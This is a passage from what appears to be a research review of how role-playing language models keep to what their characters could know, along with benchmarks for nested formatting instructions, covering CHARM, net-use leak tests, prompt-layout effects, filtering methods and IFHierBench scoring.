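They compared editing with two kinds of training on RoleRef: full fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The scores below are averages across four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

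| Method | No conflict | Role setting | Role profile | Factual | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Editing's main advantage is that it barely changed the models' performance on answerable questions, while both kinds of training made it worse. Its gains on conflicting questions were modest, and the gain on role-setting questions came almost entirely from Qwen2-7B, which had started far behind the other models. LoRA did better on questions about absent knowledge.

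Five readers of the novels also rated replies from Llama 3 8B. With editing, their scores rose from 1.62 to 1.78 on role-profile questions but stayed at 1.02 on absent knowledge, where GPT-4o's scores had risen from 0.75 to 0.89. The readers gave editing and full fine-tuning the same overall average, 1.57, against 1.53 for the prompt alone. Editing may therefore help a model detect a conflict with its character's profile, but the evidence that it helps the model recognise an event the character missed is weak.

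Liu and colleagues tested general ability with MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that includes role-play. On role-play, the edited version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.15, against 8.00 after LoRA and 7.55 after full fine-tuning, and the edited versions of two other models also scored highest. The paper doesn't report scores for the unedited models, so the comparison shows that editing harms role-play less than training does, but not whether editing harms it at all.

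### Labels that people could dispute

In RoleKE-Bench, an unknown error must come from a later era than the character, and the right reply is to express doubt or refuse. That rule suits names and history but is too strict for reasoning. Suppose a user describes a spectroscope to Isaac Newton as a slit, a prism and a scale that shows where each colour falls. Newton couldn't know its name or inventor, but he had split sunlight with prisms himself and could say a good deal about how it might work. It would be fairer to let him reason from anything the user has told him, and to fail him only for stating facts he could neither have known nor worked out, such as the inventor's name.

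The question put to King about his father is also disputable. Zhang and colleagues criticise Llama 3 8B for flatly denying that van Rossum was his father, because King should have been baffled by the mention of Python. But King knew who his father was, and he could have shown bafflement while denying the claim: "No, my father is a minister, and I've never heard of this man." Llama's reply called van Rossum the creator of Python, but that description was already in the question, so repeating it is poor evidence that the model used knowledge King lacked.

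Characters may have heard about events they weren't present for, which makes questions about those events harder to label. TimeChara handles this well with Hermione, who may repeat what she has heard about the flying car as long as she doesn't claim to have been in it. RoleRef's absent-knowledge questions are less clear. When Gandalf is asked whether he was there for Goldberry's farewell, the natural reply is "No", which answers the question. On one of the nine ratings, a reply scores zero if it doesn't recognise the need to refuse, so a strict grader could mark down a good answer. Some of the low scores may come from this. Gandalf may also know what happened at the farewell, since he tells Frodo, when Frodo wakes in Rivendell, that he has learned much about the journey from listening to Frodo talk in his sleep.

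Some facts could not have reached the character even as rumour. El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a Russian monk in the year 1125 and asked who directed the film *Inception*. It replied that the question was about events far beyond his time, but still named Christopher Nolan, introducing the claim with "It is said". The researchers graded answers with a keyword check, which works here because the monk could not know Nolan's name. The check would fail with Hermione, who may mention the same facts as Ron but must not claim to have seen them.

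Speculation is even harder to test. TimeChara's labels forbid any expression that reveals a future event, but a user could ask Harry, in his fifth year, to guess whom he will marry. He is allowed to guess, and if he names Ginny Weasley, a single reply can't show whether the model guessed luckily or used its knowledge of the ending. Repeating the question fifty times would help, since real guesses would often be wrong. A character's date of death can also leave some doubt about what they knew. Someone who died in January 1933 knew that Franklin Roosevelt had won the election, even though Roosevelt didn't take office until March. Bai and colleagues accept that some users may want a dead character to talk about the present, and they leave open which behaviour is best.

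Test-makers usually remove cases like these. Zhang and colleagues discarded anything that one of their three reviewers rejected, and Ahn and colleagues left out false claims about future events, because a character can't correct a mistake about something that hasn't happened yet. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also means a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a rumour or a guess. Researchers could keep some disputed items by publishing the reviewers' votes with them and giving partial credit for any reply that a good share of the reviewers accepted.

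## Recognising a limit and still answering beyond it

When GPT-4o played the monk of 1125, it recognised a limit but did not keep to it. It replied that *Inception* lay far beyond his time and then named the director anyway. Most replies don't show whether the model recognised the limit. If the monk had answered only "Christopher Nolan", the model might have overlooked the date, or it might have noticed the date and answered regardless. A model that overlooked the date may need better information about the monk, whereas one that noticed it needs a way to act on that recognition. Two studies from autumn 2026 distinguish these failures by asking about the limit in one conversation and testing whether the model keeps to it in another.

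### Who taught Beth Harmon to play chess?

*CHARM* has 40 characters, eight from each of five regions: the US and UK, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are historical, such as Shakespeare, Confucius and Don Quixote. In the main test, the model plays these historical characters. Some questions are about modern things, and others are about a contemporary person or fictional character from the same region, whom the historical character could not have heard of.

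The model first answers a yes/no awareness question. As Shakespeare, it might have to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, and it should answer "No". In a separate conversation, still as Shakespeare, it gets a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play. The five options are the true answer (the custodian at her orphanage), three false ones, and "I cannot answer that question", which is the right choice. Questions about modern things work the same way. Shakespeare should deny knowing what a smartphone is, and then decline to say what he does when its battery dies.

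Together the two answers give four possible outcomes.

| | Declines the multiple-choice question | Picks an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says he doesn't know Beth Harmon | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| Says he knows her | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

The compliance gap is the share of all cases in the top right cell. The last two columns below split it by question type.

| Model | Aware (%) | Declined (%) | Recognition failure (%) | Compliance gap (%) | Gap, modern things (%) | Gap, other people (%) |
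|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 72.1 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 10.5 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 21.5 | 37.4 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

For all six models, the compliance gap was larger than the rate of recognition failure. A single score for declining would be misleading without the awareness column, because Qwen3-8B declined more often than GPT-5.5 but also claimed far more often to know things its character couldn't.

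GPT-5.5's overall gap of 50.3% is an average of two very different results. The model almost always declined to discuss Shakespeare's phone battery, but it answered nearly every question about people like Beth Harmon. The published counts suggest that it never declined a question about anyone it had separately denied knowing. The wording may explain part of this, because a question about "your smartphone" gives Shakespeare a possession he obviously never had, while the question about Beth Harmon is ordinary trivia with the right answer among the options. The prompt includes an instruction to choose the answer the character would most likely give, but no information about what the character knows.

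### True answers and false ones

A model can pick the custodian by luck, so *CHARM* also asks it the question when it is playing Beth Harmon. The researchers count a parametric override if the model denied knowing Beth when playing Shakespeare but picked the custodian anyway, and also picked him when playing Beth. "Parametric" means that the fact comes from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

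The check confirmed 510 of GPT-5.5's 519 true answers, all 388 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 51 of Qwen3-8B's 101. The models also answered most of the questions correctly when they were given no role. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost certainly knew these facts and used them while playing a role that excluded that knowledge.

GPT-4o had the largest compliance gap, but it behaved differently. In the 588 cases where it denied knowing the person, it chose the true answer only 60 times, or about 10%, and a false one in nearly all the others. Random guessing among the four answers would have been right about 25% of the time, so GPT-4o seems to have avoided the true answer without declining to answer. A game designer might prefer a simulated Shakespeare who guesses wrongly, since he reveals nothing, to one who says he can't answer. The compliance gap counts true and false answers as the same failure, so GPT-4o's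 72.1% greatly overstates how often it revealed facts.

The gap also varied by region. Averaged over the six models, it was 58.5% for Spanish characters, 50.2% for English-speaking ones, 48.6% for Chinese, 39.7% for Indonesian and 38.9% for Korean. The researchers suggest that models know more about well-documented characters and so are less able to withhold those facts. That fits the low figures for Korean and Indonesian characters, but then the English-speaking characters should have the largest gap. Qwen3-8B had its largest gap on Korean characters and its smallest on Chinese ones. Each region had only four historical and four contemporary characters, so a few of them could account for much of the pattern. The researchers themselves call these differences broad tendencies.

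### When declining is always right

"No" is the right answer to every awareness question, and declining is the right answer to every question in the second stage. A program that ignored the questions and always gave those two replies would score 100% on both. This can't explain the compliance gap, since such a program wouldn't have one, but it does make the awareness scores weaker evidence. A model might have learned that historical characters say "No" to anything beginning "Do you know", and it would then score well without recognising any limit on their knowledge. Asking Shakespeare whether he knows Ben Jonson, a playwright who was his friend, would test for this. The extra tests in the appendices don't include any questions to a historical character about something he should know.

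The questions put to Beth Harmon come closest to testing whether a model declines selectively, because declining is the wrong answer there. But the published results cover only the cases where the model had already given the true answer while playing someone else, so they can't show whether Gemini 3.5 Flash, which declined most often, was being selective. The researchers could settle this by publishing each model's score on all 736 of these questions.

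Some "No" labels are also doubtful. The list of historical characters, which should cover people from before 1900, includes the film boxer Rocky Balboa. A model playing him must therefore deny knowing of Steve Jobs or get a lower awareness score, although "Yes" would be a sensible answer because Rocky's later films take place in the 2010s.

In one of the extra tests, GPT-4o answered the awareness question first in the same conversation. It then declined 80.6% of the questions about other people, up from 10.4%, which suggests an easy remedy. For example, after saying as Shakespeare that it didn't know Beth Harmon, the model mostly declined to discuss her chess teacher. The researchers point out that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous reply. Asking next about Ben Jonson, whom Shakespeare knew, would help test that here too, because a model that was only repeating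 its refusal would also decline that question.

### Scenes that differ by one fact

*CHARM* tests models on facts they learned in training. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang instead used the prompt to supply the fact that the character shouldn't know. In one scene, the character hears two mechanics say in Spanish that somebody has hidden a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they were talking about. The model can read Spanish, but the prompt lists the languages the character knows and Spanish isn't one of them, so the model has to answer as someone who didn't understand the mechanics.

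In 288 of the 480 scenes, the character either doesn't know the language or can't hear the speech. The other 192 also include actions the character can't see and private messages addressed to someone else.

A character might name the right place by guessing, so each scene has a second version that differs only in the hidden fact. In one pair, a man called Alex says out of earshot that the glove is in the church in the first version, and that the broom is in the stairwell in the second. Qwen3.5-9B, playing the character who couldn't hear him, reported the correct object and place both times, which it could hardly have done by guessing. It also added each time that Alex hadn't been speaking to the character directly.

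Zhang turns this comparison into a score called net use:

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

Suppose a model replies 100 times to each version. In the glove version, 70 replies mention the glove or the church and 5 mention the broom or the stairwell, a difference of 65 percentage points. In the broom version, 66 replies mention the broom or the stairwell and 3 mention the glove or the church, a difference of 63 points. Net use is the average, 64 points. A character who always suggested looking in the church would score +100 in the glove version and −100 in the broom version, for an average of zero. Guesses cancel out only across many replies, so net use can't identify which individual replies contained a leak.

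Across 11 models with publicly downloadable weights, net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 for speech the character couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 on both. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden fact.

The models mostly recognised the limits. Zhang showed them the same scenes and asked, out of character, whether the character understood the speech. Ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time, and net use in the scenes they judged correctly was 68.4 points. The result for hearing is less clear because Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano misread many of the scenes, so part of the 72.2 reflects failure to recognise the limit. Some replies acknowledged the limit and still leaked what was said, as when a character complained, "I can't understand a word they're saying.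 Something about the parking lot, though."

The companion's question was only part of the cause. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said, and 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. The hidden facts also affected characters' choices. When characters had to pick one of two places to search, changing the hidden fact raised the share choosing the matching place by 49 to 63 points. This matters in a game because a guard who acted on a plan he couldn't have heard would spoil it as much as one who repeated the plan.

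The prompts behind the 66.7 figure only listed the character's languages, so the model had to infer that the character didn't speak Spanish. Adding an explicit statement that the character didn't speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points, but six models still scored between 39 and 69.

### Commercial models and permitted use

A character who never repeated anything would have a net use of zero. Zhang therefore also measured permitted use, the share of replies that contain the fact when the character is allowed to know it, for example because they speak Spanish. *CHARM* lacks this control. The table gives both scores for six commercial models and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model.

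| Model | Net use, unknown language | Net use, unheard speech | Permitted use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

Five of the six commercial models rarely leaked, and all six repeated nearly everything they were free to repeat. Models can clearly do the task without just staying silent.

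These results look much better than GPT-5.5's in *CHARM*, but the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Zhang tested newer models, stated the limit in the prompt and allowed free replies. *CHARM* required the model to infer the limit and included the true answer among the multiple-choice options. Running the *CHARM* questions without the options would show how much the format contributes to the difference in results.

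Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models, but raising its reasoning effort from low to high cut its net use for unknown languages from 26.0 to 3.0 points, while its permitted use stayed at 100%. Few of the open-weight models improved in the same way. Switching on reasoning in seven of them barely changed their average net use for unknown languages. Their average for unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, mostly because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on unknown languages, rising from 63 to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its reply still gave the wallet's location.

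Reasoning also gave mixed results with simulated schoolchildren. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied models that play primary-school pupils so that teachers can practise on them. Each pupil's profile includes certain misconceptions, which the model must keep during the lesson. Compared with no reasoning, high reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 break the profile slightly less often on single questions but more often in conversations.

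Xu and colleagues also found that conversation made the problem worse. They took moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much skill at subtraction and gave it the teacher's question again. It repeated the mistake 61.7% of the time when given only the question, and 88.3% when given the earlier conversation too. Some of that difference probably arose because all the chosen cases were failures that had happened in conversation, so replaying the conversation recreated the conditions in which the model had already failed. Other models mostly showed the same pattern, though, so a test that uses only single questions may well be too lenient.

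### Changing the layout of the prompt

Zhang's two sets of prompts gave conflicting results for some models. Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first set, which had a detailed character sheet and arranged the scene data differently. In the second, plainer set, it scored zero when the companion asked the same kind of question. To find out why, Zhang moved features of the first set into the second, one at a time.

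For Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the scene data raised net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B was much less sensitive to the layout, but its net use rose from 9 to 68 with the other character sheet. For Falcon-H1-34B, rewording the question raised net use from 31 to 100. None of these changes affected whether the character could hear.

Some of the commercial models were vulnerable too. With all four features changed at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1.

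A developer could therefore test a character thoroughly, later reorganise the game's data, and bring back a leak that the tests had ruled out. A benchmark with a single prompt format has the same weakness. *CHARM* varies the wording of its awareness questions about modern things but keeps the surrounding prompt the same within each stage, so its scores may depend on that prompt as well as on the model. Running each item in several layouts and publishing the worst result alongside the average would show more fairly how a character will behave in a real product.

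### Keeping the fact away from the model

Zhang also tried several ways to stop the leaks. One of these, the list-first prompt, has the model write down what the character can perceive and understand, then reply from that list. It cut net use by 64.7% on average and lowered permitted use by only 2 points. But the hidden fact can get into the list, as it did in 91% of GLM-4.7-Flash's lists for speech in an unknown language.

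Other methods change the scene before the model replies. In self-filtering, the model is the one that edits the scene. In event removal, software deletes any event the character couldn't perceive. In what Zhang calls the character view, software replaces the event with whatever the character could have observed, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The table gives averages for six open-weight models on two kinds of hidden event.

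| Method | Unheard speech: net use | Unheard speech: permitted use (%) | Private messages: net use | Private messages: permitted use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 57.2 | 89.7 | 56.8 | 94.2 |
| Whole scene with an added rule | 34.4 | 93.4 | 31.3 | 96.8 |
| Self-filtering | 47.7 | 93.5 | 4.8 | 53.0 |
| Event removal | 0.1 | 89.1 | −0.1 | 90.9 |
| Character view | 0.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 90.9 |

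Self-filtering let through most of the speech that the character had not heard, but it also removed many private messages that the character was allowed to read. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a line of Japanese to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese.

Both software methods stopped the leaks, but the character view produced better role-play. In a separate test with four models, characters given the character view always reported the part of an event they could observe, while after event removal they did so only 32% of the time. For example, a witness who saw Alex put something away should be able to say so, even if the object was out of sight.

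*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives another reason not to have the model do the filtering itself. Jeon and Lee gave models short stories in which a character holds a false belief, and compared ways of prompting them to answer from the character's point of view. Models did better when they stated what the character does and doesn't know than when they deleted the events the character missed. On one set of stories, GPT-3.5 scored 86.0% with the first method and 70.4% with the second. Jeon and Lee attribute the difference to the strict output formats that deletion usually requires, and show a case where the model deleted an event it should have kept. Their models were old and the task wasn't role-play, but the result fits Zhang's experience with self-filtering.

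For a game or a simulation, the character view seems best if the software correctly records who can perceive what. It can't help with *CHARM*'s questions or with Evan Brightcode and his platelets, because those facts are in the model's parameters and editing the prompt can't remove them. Those cases need another method, such as asking about the limit first or training the model to refuse.

### Why models answer anyway

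One explanation is that models can't reliably suppress facts they have stored. The override results support this, as does work outside role-play. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before January 2023. The models did better on events from before their training ended than on events from after it, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. The remaining 52% is unlikely to be due to the later events being harder to predict, because on questions from the last months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered the period, did much better than GPT-5.1, whose training didn't. The written reasoning gave little warning of the problem, since models built for reasoning hardly ever mentioned events after the January 2023 cutoff but kept more of the advantage than the others.

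The influence can be too small to show when the model is questioned. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, had models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. The researchers paired each real name with an invented one, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". In a separate check, two models answered 96 questions each, and their respondents never claimed to know a real item. But across five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale.

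Lee and colleagues accept that real names may simply sound more convincing. That can't easily explain why household chemicals with a known hazard scored 0.57 points lower than their twins, mostly on questions about safety. The models seem to have used what they knew about the chemicals while denying that they knew them.

Stored facts can't explain Zhang's results, because the models had never seen those gloves and churches before. Zhang suggests that the cause may be fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters miss. A model trained on a lot of fiction may continue any scene from an omniscient point of view. To test this, Zhang had models write the character's line as the scene's author instead of as the character. Net use was 76 points for unknown languages and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in ordinary role-play. Both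 this explanation and the simpler one, that models use whatever is in the prompt, predict similar scores, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, found the same kind of mistake without any role-play. In one of their stories, a dog chasing a stick finds an injured person in the bushes, out of its owner's sight. The model has to choose what the owner does next. People chose correctly 92% of the time, for example by having the owner look for the dog instead of calling an ambulance. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 23 points lower, and GPT-5.4 got 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

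*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) is older and sometimes relevant here, but it is weaker evidence. In it, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral wrote better conversations when one model knew both characters' secrets than when two models each knew one side. Any writer would find the job easier if they knew everyone's goals, whatever they had read.

A third possibility is that models can work out what a character knows but do so only when something prompts them. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) describe a woman who picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside. Models correctly say she is unaware of the mould, but often predict she will report it instead of paying. Even GPT-5 scored at least 30 points lower on predicting what people would do than on judging what they knew.

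Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, reminded models of the person's state of mind before asking for the prediction. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The reminder included part of the answer, so this doesn't prove that the model could have managed alone. But Llama already scored 99.4% on what people knew, so the reminder added little that it couldn't have worked out. The improvement resembles what happened when GPT-4o answered the awareness question first, and when Zhang's models listed the character's perceptions.

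This third explanation seems the best supported, because it covers both facts from training and facts in the prompt. It also fits the effect of layout better than the other two. A model that couldn't suppress facts, or that always wrote as an all-knowing author, should go beyond the limit in any layout. But Gemma-4-31B kept to the limit perfectly in one layout and broke it in another. It may have learned to apply the limit only when the prompt looks a certain way.

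The all-seeing habit could still add to the problem, and a small change to Zhang's experiment would test this. The model would get the same full scene but write the character's diary entry for that evening instead of a line of dialogue. Diaries contain only what the writer noticed, so if the model learned the habit from fiction, the leak should be smaller. If models use whatever is in the prompt, the diary should mention the mirror too.

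## Rules nested inside a role and inside a reply

A model playing a guard in a game might keep to what the guard could hear and still produce a line that the software can't display. A single format rule is usually easy to state and check, but rules are harder to follow and score when several apply at once or each applies to a different part of the reply.

### Three things called "nested"

In RoleMRC, a nested instruction is a format rule added to a role, such as a requirement that Evan Brightcode end his reply with an emoji. The rule affects how his reply looks but not what he should tell the user.

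Other tests connect rules by logic. Evan's instructions might be to use a comparison if the user is a beginner and to show code otherwise. The model then has to work out which rule applies before following it.

A rule can also apply to just one part of a reply. For example, a game might limit Evan's speech to twelve words without limiting the stage direction before it. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule by its scope (the part it governs), its target (what to measure there) and its range (the values allowed). In this example, the scope is Evan's speech, the target is the number of words, and the range is zero to twelve. Scopes can also be nested, as in "the final sentence of every paragraph".

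These meanings overlap, since an emoji at the end of a reply has to be in one particular place. The word "hierarchical" is also ambiguous. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) uses it for parts inside other parts, while *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) uses it for the system prompt's priority over the user.

### Chains and choices

The main test of rules connected by logic is ComplexBench, which Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) presented in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions for scoring the replies. In the simplest type, "And", every rule applies at once, as when a summary must use bullet points and stay within 100 words. A "Chain" sets several tasks in order, such as giving the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its influence. In a "Selection", the task depends on a condition.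 For example, the model should describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't, so it should describe the *Mona Lisa* in Chinese. A branch of a Selection can contain another Selection or a Chain.

The scoring takes these connections into account. If r is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", the final result for a question q is its own result multiplied by those of all the questions it depends on:

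r′(q) = r(q) × r(p₁) × r(p₂) × …

This scoring works well for choices. A model that describes the *Mona Lisa* in English has taken the wrong branch, so it gets no credit for following that branch's rules. For chains the scoring can be too strict, because a model that gets the painting's date wrong would also lose credit for a good account of its influence. Suppose a chain has three tasks with one question each, and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently. It would get credit for the three questions 90%, 81% and 73% of the time, an average of 81%. GPT-4 scored 88% on "And" instructions and 77% on chains, so much of that difference could come from the scoring.

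Wen, Ke and colleagues also noticed that a model could do well on choices by always taking the same branch. When there were two branches, the instruction writers had made the first one correct about 70% of the time. The researchers therefore wrote extra versions with different correct branches, for example by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting called *Galloping Horse*. In a stricter test that required a model to get every version right, GPT-4 succeeded on only 14.9% of the groups in which one choice contained another. That score is from 2024, but the method is still useful. For example, testing Evan's rule about comparisons and code would require both a beginner and an expert.

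### Building a prompt as a tree

IFHierBench, from July 2026, tests whether models follow rules that apply to parts of a reply. Mao and Chen first looked at 1,232 prompts from applications on GitHub. Of the 606 that specified a format, 411 had at least one part inside another, but only 25 went three or more levels deep. Their test has 600 prompts, 150 at each depth from 0 to 3. It uses 35 types of rule, of which 10 concern structure, such as headings or the length of a list, and 25 concern the text itself, such as keywords, capital letters or word counts.

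A depth 0 prompt might be to write a poem about a cat, all in lower case. A depth 1 prompt might be to write a rap with a section headed "Imagery" and put only that section in capitals.

Mao and Chen's main example starts from a request for a news brief of no more than 80 words. GPT-5.4 removes the existing word limit, collects vocabulary related to the task, and lists the formats that would suit a news brief. A program then chooses one of them, in this case JSON, a text format in which software stores data under named keys. From there it grows a tree of rules, finishing each branch before starting the next:

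- The whole reply is a JSON object with the keys "headline" and "bullets".
  - The headline contains "report" and "policy" and has at most 60 characters.
  - The bullets are a list of three items.
    - Each item has at most 15 words.

Before adding a rule, the program checks a conflict matrix, a table of rules that can't apply together to the same part of a reply. For example, a headline can't be entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case. But one part can be in capitals and another in lower case, so the program has to check each part separately.

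Some conflicts depend on numbers, so the program also calculates feasibility bounds, the smallest and largest values that the rules allow. "Report" and "policy" have six letters each, so with a space between them, the headline must have between 13 and 60 characters. If the limit were ten, the lower bound would exceed the upper one and the program would reject the combination. The program also assumes an average of three to eight characters per word. A 15-word item can then have at most 120 characters, so the program wouldn't require one to have 200.

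Finally, the program turns the tree into ordinary sentences, often putting several rules in one sentence. In the finished prompt, the headline "must include 'report' and 'policy' and contain at most 60 characters".

A conflict matrix would have helped RoleMRC too, by keeping its ban on punctuation apart from stage directions in brackets.

### Checking each part in its place

Each prompt comes with a program that checks the reply. The program follows the same tree, extracting each part before testing it. For the news brief, it reads the reply as JSON and looks for the two keys. It then checks the headline's words and length, the number of items in the list, and the length of each item. If it can't find a part, that part fails along with everything inside it.

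Suppose a model writes the headline "City report backs free buses" and a bullet saying "The council will vote on the policy in May." The headline breaks the rule because it doesn't contain "policy". A flat checker, which searches the whole reply, would find the word in the bullet and wrongly count the rule as followed. Mao and Chen give a similar example in which the "Highlights" part of a financial report must mention "YoY", short for year on year. A flat checker would accept the term anywhere in the reply, even if there were no "Highlights" part.

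IFHierBench says that earlier tests can't limit a check to one part of a reply. This is slightly unfair to ComplexBench, in which a language model picks out the relevant text before a program checks it. IFHierBench improves on this by using a program for both steps, so the same reply always gets the same result.

A consistent check can still be wrong. The version of the news-brief checker printed in the paper is case-sensitive, so it would reject the headline "Report Backs New Bus Policy" even though it contains both required words. Perhaps the full version ignores case, but a correct sample reply for every prompt would help catch errors like this. It would also show that every combination of rules can be satisfied, which a table of pairwise conflicts can't guarantee.

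The checker also doesn't test whether the model did the task. The headline "report policy" with the bullets "a", "b" and "c" would satisfy every rule in the example without containing any news. In the sample prompt for depth 3, the model has to write a riddle about the word "key", but all the rules concern a list of sources inside a field for the target audience. A reply with the right list and no riddle would pass.

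### Seven models at four depths

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model satisfied every rule.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 19.8 |
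| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 48.7 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14.7 |

The best model scores just over 50% overall, but that average gives rare, deeply nested prompts as much weight as simple ones. If GPT-5.5's scores held for the mix of depths in the 606 GitHub prompts, it would pass about 59%. Zhang's tests of hidden knowledge include newer models from the same companies, which may do better here too.

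The sharpest drop is from depth 0 to depth 1, where every model lost between 37 and 53 points. Mao and Chen suggest this is because models have mostly trained on flat lists of rules. Another possible cause is that depth 1 is the first level where the checker has to find a part inside the reply. Models often put JSON inside a code block or introduce it with a sentence like "Here's your brief". A strict parser could reject the whole reply for that, even if the JSON were perfect.

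The results by rule type suggest that many failures occurred because the checker couldn't find the parts of the reply that the rules applied to. Gemini 3 Flash passed between 78% and 86% of the time on the five hardest types, but only 24% of all its rules. The higher figures must leave out rules in parts that the checker never found. Mao and Chen infer that Gemini often misses the required structure. They may be right, but they don't discuss code blocks or introductory sentences, which could also have kept the checker from finding the parts. Running the saved replies through a more lenient parser would show how many models actually left out the structure. The strict result still matters to a game developer whose software would reject the same replies.

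The later drops are also hard to interpret, because deeper prompts contain more rules. Mao and Chen published the percentage of individual rules each model passed, both at each depth and overall. For all seven models, the overall percentages are consistent with the per-depth ones if depth 0 supplied about 7% of the rules and depth 3 about 43%. With 150 prompts at each depth, a depth 3 prompt would have about six times as many rules as a depth 0 prompt. GPT-5.5 passed 60% of individual rules at depth 1 and 67% at depth 3, but its score for satisfying every rule in a prompt fell from 49% to 35%. This decline may therefore be due more to the number of rules than to how deeply they were nested.

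A better test would vary depth and the number of rules separately. *LIFT* (2026) attaches each rule to one section of a document and tracks density, the number of rules per section. If prompts at different depths had the same total number of rules and the same density, lower scores on the deeper prompts would be much better evidence that depth itself is difficult.

### Multiplying passes and failures

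The scores in the table are task-level pass rates, the share of tasks on which every instruction was satisfied. If each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the result for one reply is the product of its checks. In the news brief with "policy" in the wrong place, the five checks cover the keys, the keywords, the headline length, the number of bullets and their length:

1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0

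One failure makes the whole product zero. For N tasks, the task-level pass rate is the average of these products:

pass rate = (1/N) × [product for task 1 + … + product for task N]

This is simply a way of counting, and it makes no assumption about how the rules affect each other. Predicting the pass rate from the rates for individual rules does need an assumption. If a model follows n rules with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and following one has no effect on its chances with the others, the expected pass rate is:

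p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five independent rules at 90% each give 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table shows how quickly the expected pass rate falls as rules are added.

| Success on each rule | 1 rule | 3 rules | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

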